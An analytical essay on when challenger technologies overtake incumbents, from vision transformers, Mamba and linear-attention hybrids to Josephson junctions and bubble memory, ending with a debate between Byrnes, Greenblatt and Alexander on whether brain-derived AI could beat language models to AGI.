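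"An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" tested how much data vision transformers needed to outperform convolutional networks, using parts of a private Google collection of 303 million labeled pictures. A vision transformer did much worse than a convolutional network of similar speed when both were trained on 9 million pictures, but better with 90 million or more. On the full collection, vision transformers needed a quarter to half as much computation to reach the same accuracy.

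The convolutional networks in that comparison were ResNets, a 2015 design, with a few updates. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022) started with a standard ResNet that got 76.1 percent of ImageNet pictures right and modernized it step by step. Training it like a vision transformer raised the score to 78.8 percent. Changes to the network itself, many also borrowed from transformers, produced a design called ConvNeXt that scored 82.0 percent, compared with 81.3 for a transformer that needed similar computation. Nearly half of the total gain came from the training method, which had nothing to do with attention.

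That comparison still used a fairly small dataset, where convolution should do well. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, trained convolutional networks called NFNets on about 4 billion pictures and compared them with published vision transformers that had learned from about 3 billion. The computing columns give thousands of core-hours on two generations of Google's AI chips:

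| Network | Type | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Newer chip (TPU v4) | Older chip (TPU v3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 90.3 | 110 | 250 |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 90.2 | 120 | 210 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 90.3 | 130 | 230 |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 90.45 | 280 | Over 500 |

Smith and colleagues conclude that there is no strong evidence that vision transformers are superior in a fair comparison. Dosovitskiy and colleagues did measure vision transformers overtaking convolutional networks, but people had stopped improving the convolutional networks. *CoAtNet* (2021) had already reported 90.88 percent for a network that combined convolution with attention, which is higher than any result in the table.

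Researchers may have similarly neglected LSTMs. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) describes a redesigned LSTM as competitive in performance, with computation that grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

### Recurrence without the waiting

Transformers need a lot of memory and computation for long texts because they store a key and a value for every token they process, and use all of them to generate each new token. In an attention head (one of several attention calculations that run side by side in a layer) with keys and values of 128 numbers each, a million tokens require storing 256 million numbers. The main challengers return to the fixed-size state of recurrent networks, but update it in a way that graphics processors can handle in parallel.

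State-space models, the best known of which is Mamba (Albert Gu and Tri Dao, 2023), use an update of the form

hₜ = αₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

where h is the state and x is the input. The network calculates α and B from the current token, so it can learn when to forget and what to store. Unlike an LSTM's update, this one only multiplies the old state and adds to it, so several steps can be merged into one:

h₃ = α₃α₂h₁ + α₃B₂x₂ + B₃x₃

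A processor can work on many stretches of text at once and then join the results.

Linear attention starts from the transformer and ends up with nearly the same design. Without the softmax, the attention formula is (QKᵀ)V, which equals Q(KᵀV). The product KᵀV serves as the network's memory. It stays the same size however long the text is, and the network can build it by adding a contribution from each token. These contributions tend to interfere with one another as they accumulate, so recent versions such as Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention subtract whatever the memory already returns for a key before storing the new value.

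In *Mamba-3*, Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) ran one of the best recent like-for-like tests, training each network on the same 100 billion tokens. With 1.5 billion weights, the strongest version of Mamba-3 averaged 57.6 percent on seven language tests, and the transformer averaged 55.4. Mamba-3 was also ahead at the three smaller sizes, by 0.7, 1.4 and 2.5 points. But on two tests of extracting facts from documents, the transformer scored 48.9 and 58.4, while Mamba-3 scored 36.3 and 29.3. Mamba-3 stores what it has read in a fixed-size state, so it can't keep every detail that a later question might require.

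Replacing one layer in six with attention solved this. A hybrid of this kind, built with a simpler version of Mamba-3, scored 58.5 and 65.9 on the same two tests, better than the pure transformer. Lahoti and colleagues expect linear layers to be used mainly in such hybrids.

The Chinese company Moonshot found much the same at a larger size. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a hybrid with 48 billion weights as a direct replacement for full attention, using three layers of Kimi Delta Attention for each layer of full attention. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the paper reports scores of 51.0 for this hybrid, 47.9 for one with Gated DeltaNet and 47.2 for full attention throughout. The gain in speed is much larger. *Exact Linear Attention* (2026) reports that, with a million tokens of context, Kimi Linear takes 1.84 milliseconds per new token and a conventional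 design takes 11.48.

### Text diffusion

Text diffusion changes the order in which a model writes, but most text-diffusion models still use transformer layers. The model starts with a passage of blanks, fills in many of them at once, and refines the result over several passes. It might write 1,000 tokens in 50 passes, compared with 1,000 passes for an ordinary language model.

Google DeepMind's experimental Gemini Diffusion, from May 2025, generated nearly 1,500 tokens a second. Google compared it with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small conventional model. The diffusion model scored slightly better on one set of programming problems, 30.9 percent against 28.5, and much worse on graduate-level science questions, 40.4 percent against 56.5. Google did not say that it had trained the two models the same way, so the comparison is better evidence about the products than about the methods.

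A more controlled study, *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025), found that models that write from left to right learned more from the same computation when fresh text was plentiful. When training had to repeat a limited amount of text many times, diffusion models eventually overtook them. Diffusion could therefore become more attractive if developers run short of new text before they run short of computing power.

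### Hybrids in large models

Linear layers have spread from experiments to some of the largest open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The table combines layer counts from *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) and SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*:

| Model | Layers with full attention | Remaining layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
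| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 24 of 93 | Kimi Delta Attention |
| Qwen3.5-27B (Alibaba) | 16 of 64 | Gated DeltaNet |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 18 of 36 | Attention to nearby tokens only |

Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is the strongest evidence that the new layers work at scale. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes it as essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear, with 2.8 trillion weights instead of 48 billion. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports Moonshot's estimate that it got about 2.5 times as much improvement from training computation as it did with its previous model. That figure also reflects better data and several other changes, so linear attention's share is unknown.

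The Chinese company MiniMax adopted linear attention and then returned to full attention. MiniMax-Text-01 used linear attention in most layers, but *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) lists the later M2.5 as a full-attention model. At 32,000 tokens, M2.5 produced stored keys and values 13 times as fast as a comparable hybrid, which makes it more expensive to serve. MiniMax evidently thought full attention was worth the extra cost.

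Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the designs of their strongest models, so outsiders can't tell how common hybrids are among them. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper, to study new architectures, according to the news site Transformer (*Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*).

Whether a hybrid counts as a win for the challenger depends on the definition, as it did with the generations of optical lithography. Linear attention already makes up about three-quarters of Kimi K3's layers, but the model still learns by predicting text and still relies on full attention to look things up. It resembles Stockfish after its developers added a neural network. In both cases, developers added the challenger's best part to the incumbent. Combining the two kinds of attention layer was easy because both take the same input and produce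 the same kind of output.

### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at Google, argued in a 2020 essay, "The Hardware Lottery", that a research idea can win because it suits the chips and software of its time, even if another idea is better. Neural networks themselves lacked suitable processors for decades. An idea that runs slowly on current chips gets fewer experiments, so nobody learns how good it could become. Chips are a complement, like those in the earlier cases, and chip makers design them for the incumbent technology.

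The transformer's history fits this in part. Vaswani and colleagues considered two kinds of attention that needed similar amounts of computation in theory, and chose the one that could use existing, highly optimized code for matrix multiplication. Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that earlier attempts at attention for images were efficient in theory but used patterns that no one had managed to scale up on modern chips. The chip columns in the vision table are more direct evidence. NFNet-F7+, which its designers had optimized for the newer chip, needed less computing time than ViT-g/14 on that chip but more on the older one.

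Mamba has a similar handicap. An Nvidia H100 processor has to do about 295 operations for every byte it reads from memory to stay fully busy. Mamba does about 2.5 when it generates text, according to Lahoti and colleagues, so more than 99 percent of the chip's arithmetic capacity is idle. Transformers also spend much of their time waiting for memory when they generate text, so the idle capacity is weaker evidence of a disadvantage against them than it seems.

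Hardware can't fully explain why transformers overtook LSTMs. It explains why LSTMs trained slowly, but Gundlach and colleagues counted arithmetic operations rather than hours and found that the LSTM needed 7.9 to 29 times as many as the transformer. Kaplan and colleagues found that the LSTM did worse on later tokens even with the same number of weights. A chip that ran LSTMs perfectly would not have changed either result. It might have changed how much effort went into improving LSTMs, but experiments on the existing designs can't measure that.

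Developers can also adapt an idea to the chip. Lahoti and colleagues redesigned Mamba's update as a matrix multiplication, which let the model do up to four times as much arithmetic while generating text at about the same speed. codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* describes how Moonshot wrote its own low-level software to make Kimi Delta Attention fast enough to train a model of K3's size. Both methods were already close to matrix multiplication. A learning algorithm that could not be rewritten as matrix multiplication might need a new kind of chip before anyone could test it at scale.

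## How often challengers win, and what decided these cases

Most of the challengers in the preceding cases eventually won, but that is poor evidence about challengers in general. Historians write about steamships and transistors because those technologies succeeded, while most failures leave some patents and are remembered by only a few specialists. Suppose 10 of every 100 challengers succeed, and historians later describe 80 percent of the successes and 2 percent of the failures. Their books would cover about eight successes and two failures, so a reader would think challengers usually win, even though 90 percent of them lose.

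### Josephson junctions and bubble memory

Some of the challengers that lost had large budgets and serious backers. In the early 1960s Brian Josephson, a student at Cambridge, predicted that pairs of electrons could pass through a very thin insulating layer between two superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough. A switch built this way, called a Josephson junction, can change state in less than a billionth of a second and uses very little power.

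*Between research and development* (Mody, 2016) describes IBM's attempt to build a computer from such switches. The project grew from one researcher in the mid-1960s to about 125 people in the early 1980s, when it cost around $20 million a year. The US National Security Agency, which hoped to break Soviet codes faster, paid about a quarter of that. Robert Keyes, an IBM physicist later known as a skeptic of unconventional electronics, wrote in 1975 that superconducting devices seemed the most likely route to a much larger and faster computer.

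In 1980 IBM set up a committee to estimate how much silicon chips would improve over the next 15 years, and whether Josephson chips could improve fast enough to pass them. The committee thought a Josephson chip might someday be three to six times as fast as a silicon chip that gave off the same heat. That is a small lead over a technology that keeps improving. If silicon chips doubled in speed every three years, they would close a threefold gap in under five years and a sixfold gap in under eight.

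At the end of that year, 12 of the 15 members of an IBM task force voted to cancel the project. Joseph Logue, one of the other three, thought the management had been so bad that nobody could tell whether the technology was at fault, and IBM gave him two years to find out. A second study then concluded that the memory cells would be hard to shrink much further and that preventing errors would slow the chips somewhat. Silicon had also improved more than IBM had expected. IBM ended the project in September 1983, and a Japanese government project reached the same conclusion in 1989.

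Magnetic bubble memory, which Bell Labs developed from the late 1960s, at least reached the market. It stored each bit as a tiny magnetized spot in a thin film and used a rotating magnetic field to move the spots past a reader, so it had no moving parts. It also kept its data when the power was off. By the mid-1970s nearly every large electronics company had a team working on it, and many engineers expected it to replace disks, tapes and most other computer memory.

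Texas Instruments began selling bubble memory in 1977, and Intel brought out a one-megabit version in 1979. But semiconductor memory was already much faster, and hard disks were getting cheaper and holding more data every year. Texas Instruments and three other large companies gave up on the technology in 1981. The Computer History Museum's *4 Mbit bubble memory array* lists video games and machine-tool controllers among the few uses of bubble memory. Flash memory later took over its remaining niche, equipment exposed to too much vibration for a disk drive.

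There were many more failures like these. In *The Diverse Ecology of Electronic Materials*, Mody quotes Rolf Landauer, an IBM physicist who spent much of his career judging such proposals. Landauer listed seven alternatives to conventional computer circuits that had come and gone, including Josephson junctions, tunnel diodes and circuits that used flowing fluid. He thought Josephson junctions, bubble memory and the battery-powered car had all deserved a real trial, and he warned that a decision to drop such a technology might not be permanent. He has since turned out to be right about the car, so a count of failures can also mislead, because some of the technologies counted only needed more time.

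### Thirty-six technologies in seven markets

A better estimate needs a sample that includes technologies that lost. In *Demystifying Disruption*, Sood and Tellis (2010) tried to cover every technology that companies had ever sold in seven markets: lighting, data transfer, computer memory, printers, monitors, music recording and painkillers. They found 36 and collected 1,942 technology-years of data (one technology followed for one year is one technology-year).

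The study defined a technology by its scientific principle, so incandescent bulbs and LEDs are separate technologies, but the switch from carbon to tungsten filaments is an improvement within one. For each market, it used the measure of performance that mattered most to ordinary buyers, such as light per watt for lamps or dots per square inch for printers. The dominant technology was the one that performed best on that measure when a new one went on sale. A technology disruption occurred whenever a new technology passed the dominant one. The study separately recorded whether the new technology took the larger share of the market and whether a company selling it passed the leading company.

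Of the 36 technologies, 20 (about 55 percent) passed the dominant technology in performance. This is much higher than the one-in-ten rate in the invented example, but most of the 20 were already ahead when they went on sale. Seventeen of the 36 started out worse than the dominant technology, as steamships and transistors did, and only six of those (about 35 percent) later passed it. Even if the 17 were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 59 percent.

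Sood and Tellis also report that entrants, meaning companies not already in the market, caused only 8 percent of the overtakings with a technology that was initially worse. That is about two cases, so established companies introduced most of the six technologies that came from behind. This is evidence against the popular story of a small newcomer defeating a giant with a crude product. Because the figure depends on who introduced the technology, it is not an estimate of the odds that a technology which starts out worse will win.

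About 88 percent of the inferior newcomers cost more than the dominant technology at launch, as transistors did, but those with a lower price were more likely to succeed.

Sood and Tellis found four cases in which a technology lost the technical lead and regained it, two in lighting and two in computer memory. Gas-discharge lamps, for example, stopped improving and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, then improved a great deal after almost two decades and passed them again. Sood and Tellis found no case in which a technology or a company regained its lead in the market, so market leadership seems to last longer than technical leadership.

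Often both technologies survive. *Ensuring Market Entry or Survival During Disruptive Technology Innovation* (Chandrasekaran, Tellis and James) studied seven pairs of older and newer technologies across 105 countries. It found that dominant companies often failed once the new technology took off, but some customers kept using both.

### What the 55 percent leaves out

The sample of 36 still omits every technology that never reached the market. IBM never sold a Josephson computer, so its project would not count as a failure. Bubble memory did go on sale, but Sood and Tellis do not list it separately. It stored data magnetically, so their definition would probably put it in the same category as the hard disks that outcompeted it. Both omissions make challengers look more successful than they were.

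The sample also includes technologies that had not yet had time to win. LEDs went on sale for lighting in 1971 and had not passed the best lamps by 2000, when the lighting data end. They have since become the most efficient common lamps. If they were counted, seven of the 17 technologies would have come from behind, instead of six. In Sood and Tellis's statistical model, the chance of overtaking falls steeply once a technology has been on sale for 25 years, but LEDs took longer than that.

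The success rate depends heavily on what counts as a separate technology. Seven of the ten lithography challengers that Adner and Kapoor studied became dominant, but most of them were new kinds of optical machine. Under Sood and Tellis's definition, all the optical machines would count as one technology, and the challengers would be X-rays, electron beams and EUV. Of these three, only EUV took over, for the finest layers.

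The number of overtakings also depends on how performance is measured. When Sood and Tellis repeated their analysis of printers using resolution per dollar, they found just one overtaking, with inkjet printers passing dot-matrix printers in 1987.

They also tested the model's predictions by leaving out one technology at a time, fitting the model to the other 35, and using the missing technology's characteristics at launch to forecast whether it would overtake. The model correctly identified 75 percent of the technologies that overtook and 63 percent of those that did not. At those rates, a forecast that a technology will overtake would be right about 71 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for someone who predicted success every time. Even this modest gain may be overstated, because the other 35 technologies included later ones whose histories a forecaster could not have known at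 the time.

### Progress in steps

In an earlier paper, *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovations* (2005), Sood and Tellis followed 14 technologies and found that few improved along a smooth S-curve. Most stayed level for years, then jumped, then stayed level again. Sood, James and colleagues built a model of this pattern in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (2012) and tested it on 25 technologies. It predicted performance better than smooth curves, including the logistic curve and Moore's law, the rule that chips improve by a constant percentage each year.

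Some of the steps come from how performance was measured. The 2010 study rated each technology by the best product on sale, so a technology's record stays flat until someone launches a better product, even if engineers are making steady progress. But the gas-discharge lamp's record stayed flat for many years, which is too long to explain this way, and the lamp had still not reached its limit.

The 2012 paper also bears on the "sailing ship effect", the idea that competition pushes established technologies to improve. Sood and colleagues found that technologies with more rivals improved in smaller steps and after longer waits, the opposite of what the effect would predict. One possible reason is that rival technologies compete for the same money and researchers. Some markets may also be both crowded and difficult, but the result doesn't support the idea that a new rival usually speeds up the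 incumbent.

### Sudden jumps

Overtaking might also happen too abruptly for anyone to prepare. For AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last updated substantially in 2020, researchers looked for sudden jumps in 38 measures of progress, from the height of buildings to the power of explosives. They expressed the size of each jump as the number of years by which it beat the previous trend:

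jump = (new value − old value) / previous yearly progress − years since the old value

Suppose a measure had been rising by 2 a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention now takes it to 800. At the old rate, that increase would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years.

The researchers found 88 jumps of at least ten years, from 63 events. Many of the jumps occurred in patchy data where the earlier trend was unclear. Only ten events produced a jump of more than a century that was also a clear break from the earlier trend, and 12 of the 38 measures had at least one such jump. They deliberately chose measures they expected to contain jumps, so they treat these figures as a rough upper limit for technology in general.

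A challenger can take over a field without a large jump. AI Impacts found that AlexNet's victory in image recognition was not a jump of even ten years. The winning error rate had fallen by 2.4 points the year before, and AlexNet then cut it from 25.8 to 15.3 percent:

(25.8 − 15.3) / 2.4 − 1 = 3.4 years

This estimate rests on a trend drawn from only two data points. AI Impacts also found no jump of ten years' worth of progress in the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018, but those ratings came from a Swedish list that did not include AlphaZero, which DeepMind never released.

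The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic was a real jump in speed. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, points out that the Wright brothers' first airplane was already about as fast as the best ocean liners of its decade. But an airplane could not compete with liners on the Atlantic until it could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The first to do so, in 1919, crossed about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Airplanes had been getting faster for 16 years, but that progress did not appear in the record for crossing the Atlantic.

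### The cases side by side

The next table compares seven of the contests from the preceding sections. The head start is the time from the incumbent's first practical use to the challenger's first working version. The crossing date for steamships is when they became competitive for carrying grain on the North Atlantic, and for transistors it is when the average germanium transistor became as cheap as the average tube.

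| Challenger and incumbent | Head start (years) | First niche | Years from niche to crossing | What removed the bottleneck | Complements | Extension of the incumbent | First to the main threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steamships, sailing ships | Thousands | River passengers, 1807 | 63 | Engines that burned less coal | New: coaling stations, Suez Canal | Cheaper, lighter metal ships | No single threshold |
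| Transistors, vacuum tubes | 41 | Hearing aids, 1952 | 10 | Cheaper manufacturing, then chips | New circuit designs | Nuvistor | Tubes: large electronic computer, 1945 |
| EUV, optical lithography | At least 14 | None | Ahead at launch | A bright, reliable light source | New masks and resists | Multiple patterning | Optical: 7 nm chips, 2018 |
| Neural networks, hand-engineered features (vision) | None | Bank checks, mid-1990s | About 17 | Labeled photographs, graphics processors | Mostly reused | Very little by 2012 | Neural networks: human error rate on ImageNet, 2015 |
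| Learned evaluation, hand-written evaluation (chess) | Over 30 | None | Ahead at launch | Chips for neural networks | Reused | Stockfish added a small network | Hand-written: world champion, 1997 |
| Neural networks, search with random games (Go) | 9 | None | Ahead at launch | Training on millions of positions | Reused, including the search | None in time | Neural networks: top professional, 2016 |
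| Transformers, recurrent networks | 20 | None | Ahead at launch | Training on all the words at once | Reused | Redesigned recurrent layers, later | No single threshold |

Four of the seven challengers were ahead when they first appeared in public, which makes their takeovers look quicker than they were. EUV had finer resolution than immersion when it entered production, 33 years after the first EUV images. AlphaZero passed Stockfish after four hours of training, but it depended on decades of work on neural networks.

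### Conditions that recur, and cases that break them

Technologies that started out worse needed someone to pay for them until they could compete. Governments paid for mail steamers, and hearing-aid users and the American armed forces paid for early transistors. Transformers are an exception, because they beat recurrent networks in their first published tests. But early support did not guarantee success. IBM and the National Security Agency supported Josephson junctions for years, and bubble memory had rich backers and a niche. A niche seems to help most when solving its problems also improves the technology for the main market. Mail steamers gave engine builders a reason to save coal, which later made cargo steamers profitable. Bubble memory's niche customers valued its toughness, but in the main market it was losing to hard disks on price.

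Challengers took over faster when they could reuse existing complements, as in speech and image recognition. I-line lithography could reuse masks and resists, but it still took over slowly because G-line machines kept improving. EUV lithography succeeded even though it needed new masks and resists. Needing new complements therefore seems to affect when a challenger wins more than whether it wins.

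A stalled incumbent is easier to beat. Hand-engineered vision features had almost stopped improving by 2012, and progress in Go programs had slowed before AlphaGo. But sail freight rates were still falling steeply a few years before steam took over the grain trade from San Francisco, and X-ray lithography failed against an incumbent that was barely improving.

Several winners had an advantage that grew. The transformer's lead over recurrent networks grew with the computing budget, and the transistor's lead over tubes grew as manufacturers fitted more transistors on a chip. Josephson chips, by contrast, promised a modest lead that was shrinking as silicon improved. EUV was an exception to this pattern because its wavelength never changed. It gained ground because immersion machines needed more and more exposures to print finer patterns, which raised the cost of using them.

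A challenger with a growing advantage may also fail to replace the incumbent if the incumbent's makers can adopt the challenger's most useful part. Stockfish's developers could do this with the learning programs, but tube makers could not build part of a chip into a vacuum tube.

In the five contests that had a threshold, the outcome depended on whether the incumbent could reach it before the challenger was ready, as in the worked example at the beginning. The incumbent did so in three (chess, electronic computing and 7 nm chips), but not in image recognition or Go.

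That score of three to two depends on the choice of thresholds, and people usually decide which threshold mattered after something has reached it. Transistors would have won if the goal in electronics had been a computer with a million switches, as would learned evaluation if the goal in chess had been to beat the best program of 2016.

### Why seven cases are not enough

The table cannot show how likely a new challenger is to win, because it includes no challenger that failed completely. It also cannot show which conditions matter most. Six conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, and seven cases cover at most seven of them. With so few cases, anyone who knows the results can find an explanation that fits them all.

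The seven cases are also not independent. Neural networks won four of them, and all four relied on the same advances in processors and training methods. Treating these as four separate confirmations of a rule would count much of the same evidence four times. The chess and Go cases are even more closely related, because DeepMind built the winning programs for both.

A list of challengers drawn up before the results were known would be better evidence. A 1986 article in Physics Today comes close to this. It names three technologies that Japanese researchers were then investigating as possible successors to silicon-based computers: Josephson junctions, gallium arsenide devices and high-electron-mobility transistors. Forty years later, none has replaced silicon in ordinary computers.

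## What the cases imply for brain-derived AI against language models

Someone who accepts that a brain-derived algorithm would have a higher ceiling than language models can still expect language models to reach AGI first. This head-start argument has three premises:

1. Language models are close to AGI, and their ceiling is high enough to reach it.
2. No brain-derived algorithm works yet.
3. Discovering one and developing it into AGI will take longer than language models need to cover their remaining distance.

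Let R be the time language models still need, D the time until someone discovers a working brain-derived algorithm, and M the time that algorithm then takes to reach AGI. The argument requires that

R < D + M

If AGI lies above the ceiling of language models, R is infinite, and the challenger wins whenever it arrives.

Chess supports the first premise, because the older kind of program reached champion level, but Go counts against it, because there the older kind stalled at the level of strong amateurs. However, progress in Go had visibly slowed before AlphaGo, as it had in computer vision before AlexNet, and language models show no such slowdown. Lithography also supports the premise, because experts kept predicting the end of optical machines decades too early.

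Hardly anyone disputes the second premise, but how much it matters varies between the cases. EUV lithography took 33 years to get from its first images to mass production, so a technology that has not yet had a first demonstration would seem hopelessly late. The transformer, however, beat recurrent networks in its first published tests, though in 2016 an observer could truthfully have said that no such network worked.

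Steamships support the third premise, since they took 63 years to get from their first niche to the North Atlantic grain trade. Speech recognition, vision and translation weaken it, because most researchers in those fields switched within two or three years of the first clear result. They could reuse their data and processors, so M was short. The cases provide very little evidence about D, because historians measure from when an invention already exists.

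### The brain as an existence proof

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, rejects the first premise. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he writes that AGI could, for example, write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue, with no human help. Byrnes believes language models will never manage this, whatever data, tools or further training their developers add.

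He doesn't fully defend that belief in the essay, but he gives one reason for it. Language models get nearly all their ability from imitating human text, which quickly takes them to the level of existing human knowledge and offers no clear way past it. Brains learn differently. Children who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with signs, whereas a language model trained on no grammatical text would never produce any. (Groups of small neural networks have developed simple shared codes without human text when researchers trained them on joint tasks, so this is a limit of imitation, not of neural networks in general.)

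Byrnes cites the brain as evidence for a better algorithm. People start companies and invent sciences without outside help, so some learning algorithm can do these things. He thinks that algorithm must be fairly simple, because its instructions fit in the genome and because the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, repeats much the same unit about 100 million times. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about how those units work.

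The brain proves that AGI is possible and that a learner can reach it with far less data than language models use. It doesn't prove that language models can't reach AGI by another route, just as birds didn't prove that fixed-wing machines couldn't fly. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs the research organization Convergent Research, questions how general the brain's advantage is. He told the publication Transformer that people may be better mainly at learning what matters in the human world, helped by built-in biases for things like faces and social decisions. If so, a copy of the cortex's learning method would lack part of what makes people learn quickly.

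### How little Byrnes thinks it would take

Byrnes's most unusual claims concern what happens after the discovery. He guesses that training a brain-like AGI from scratch would take a thousandth of the computing that went into the language models of 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so that would be 2 × 10²². Ten Nvidia H100 processors, each doing about 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need

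2 × 10²² / (10 × 10¹⁵) = 2 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 23 days

if they ran at full speed. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of groups around the world to be able to afford such a project.

He also thinks very little research would separate the first impressive version from superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He estimates 0 to 30 person-years, which is at most a team of 15 working for two years. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about language models, puts the same gap at millions of person-years.

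The estimate starts when the new method becomes clearly relevant to AGI, for instance by doing intellectual work that language models can't. Byrnes thinks most of the difficulty comes before that. He compares the new method to AlphaZero, which had to improve from random play but needed little extra work to get from skilled to superhuman. He also expects the roughly 100,000 existing papers on the details of the brain to become useful quickly once somebody understands the main idea.

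In terms of the inequality, Byrnes allows that D may be long, since he says AGI of this kind is probably 5 to 25 years away. But he thinks M is at most two years and R is infinite.

### The dispute over weaker versions

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1* that a weaker version of the new method would come first. Its developers would not yet have found the most efficient form of the algorithm, so they would run it on a very large cluster and perhaps combine it with language models. He expects that somebody would use far more hardware to train a system that could automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming processor. The new method would then speed up existing trends instead of appearing from nowhere.

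Greenblatt also argues that a simple core does not guarantee quick development. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet they took many years of research. He expects the main delay to come from improving an algorithm a thousand times less efficient than the brain until it matches the brain's efficiency.

He used DeepMind's Go programs to estimate how much computing it takes to pass through the human range. On his figures, a skilled player is about 2 standard deviations above the average player, and a strongly superhuman program is about 7.5 above. He estimates that a program of AlphaZero's kind would need 30 to 300 times as much computing to cover those 5.5 standard deviations. For AI in general he expects slower gains near the level of the best humans, about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computing. If that rate applied to the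 whole distance, the increase would be

10^(5.5/1.2) ≈ 38,000 times

Byrnes's ten processors would become 380,000, which only a very rich company could supply.

Byrnes answered with an analogy he called imperfect, comparing language models to the Go programs before AlphaGo, and the new method to AlphaGo and its successors. Language models already perform within the human range in many ways, just as the older Go programs played a respectable game, and he expects something different to go far beyond both. Greenblatt replied that the analogy supports his own view better, because it implies that language models will automate a large share of human work before a new method, using vast computing resources over a year or two, beats the best people. The history of Go has no example of a small group making such an advance with a few processors.

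Greenblatt is right about that. AlphaGo came from a well-funded laboratory, began by imitating human games and kept the search method of older Go programs. The version that learned without human games was stronger, as Byrnes would expect, but it came after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Go supports Byrnes better on the speed of progress, since programs went from losing to a strong amateur in 2014 to beating a champion in 2016.

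Byrnes and Greenblatt also disagree about whether imitation would help a brain-like system. Byrnes thinks it would get in the way, because a language model learns to repeat a confusing remark, whereas a person asks what it means. Greenblatt thinks developers would find some way to benefit from human text, because it would give them useful results sooner. AlphaGo's developers did this with human games, although Go has a much simpler goal than general intelligence.

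Another commenter argued that evolution works by small changes that each have to be useful, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of several innovations that each help by themselves. Researchers who found a few of them would have a partly capable system, and finding the rest might be slow. Byrnes answered that a partial system may well exist for years without doing anything that language models can't already do, so hardly anyone would notice it. This answer is plausible, but it means that most early evidence couldn't count against his forecast. If weak versions attract no attention, observers would see no promising brain-derived system at first, whether or not one was coming.

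### How much early versions can improve

Byrnes returned to the question in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), using language models as a test. M should be short if researchers quickly find a nearly optimal version of any new method, and long if a new method leaves room for thousands of improvements that take years to find.

Published estimates seem to favor the second possibility. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was cutting the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about four a year. Seven years at that rate would cut it by a factor of about 16,000 (4⁷). Byrnes allows for slower progress in the past and still reads Amodei as implying a factor of at least 3,000.

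He thinks most of that came from better data, from work to keep ever larger clusters of chips busy, or from counting the same gain twice. Leaving aside the transformer itself and a 2022 correction to how developers balanced model size against data, he credits changes to the core learning algorithm with less than a tenfold gain since 2018. Using only some parts of a network for each token gave a factor of two or three, five other changes gave less than 1.5 in total, and he guesses another factor of two for everything else:

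3 × 1.5 × 2 = 9

Byrnes checked this against nanochat, a small language model that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat costs $73, a roughly 600-fold saving. He suggests the saving came from factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for better use of the chips and 8 for better data, which multiply to 600. He chose the factors to fit the total, so the check shows only that his account is possible.

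Byrnes concludes from the record that brain-like AI would probably mature quickly, but he warns that such analogies are weak evidence and acknowledges that he has never trained a language model. A brain-like system would not depend on huge collections of text, so the gains from better data would not apply to it. Small training runs would also let researchers test ideas faster.

But the same figures can also support Greenblatt. A tenfold gain since 2018 is about 30 percent a year. If the first brain-derived system were a thousand times less efficient than the brain, closing the gap at that rate would take 26 years. Slow progress may mean a method started near its limit, but it may also mean improvements are hard to find. The history of language models doesn't show which explanation is right, because nobody knows how efficient a language model could be.

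### An estimate from waiting times

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander tried to estimate D without knowing what the new method would be. He used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. The transformer appeared nine years ago, so the rule gives a median wait of nine years for another advance of the same size. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, so the median wait for an advance that large is sixteen years.

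His figures follow from a simple formula. If the last such advance came a years ago, the chance of another within t years is

t / (a + t)

Setting this to 25 percent gives t = a/3. The first two rows of the table are Alexander's cases, and the third applies the same formula to another date on his list of landmarks:

| Last advance of similar size | Years ago | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
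| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multilayer networks, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

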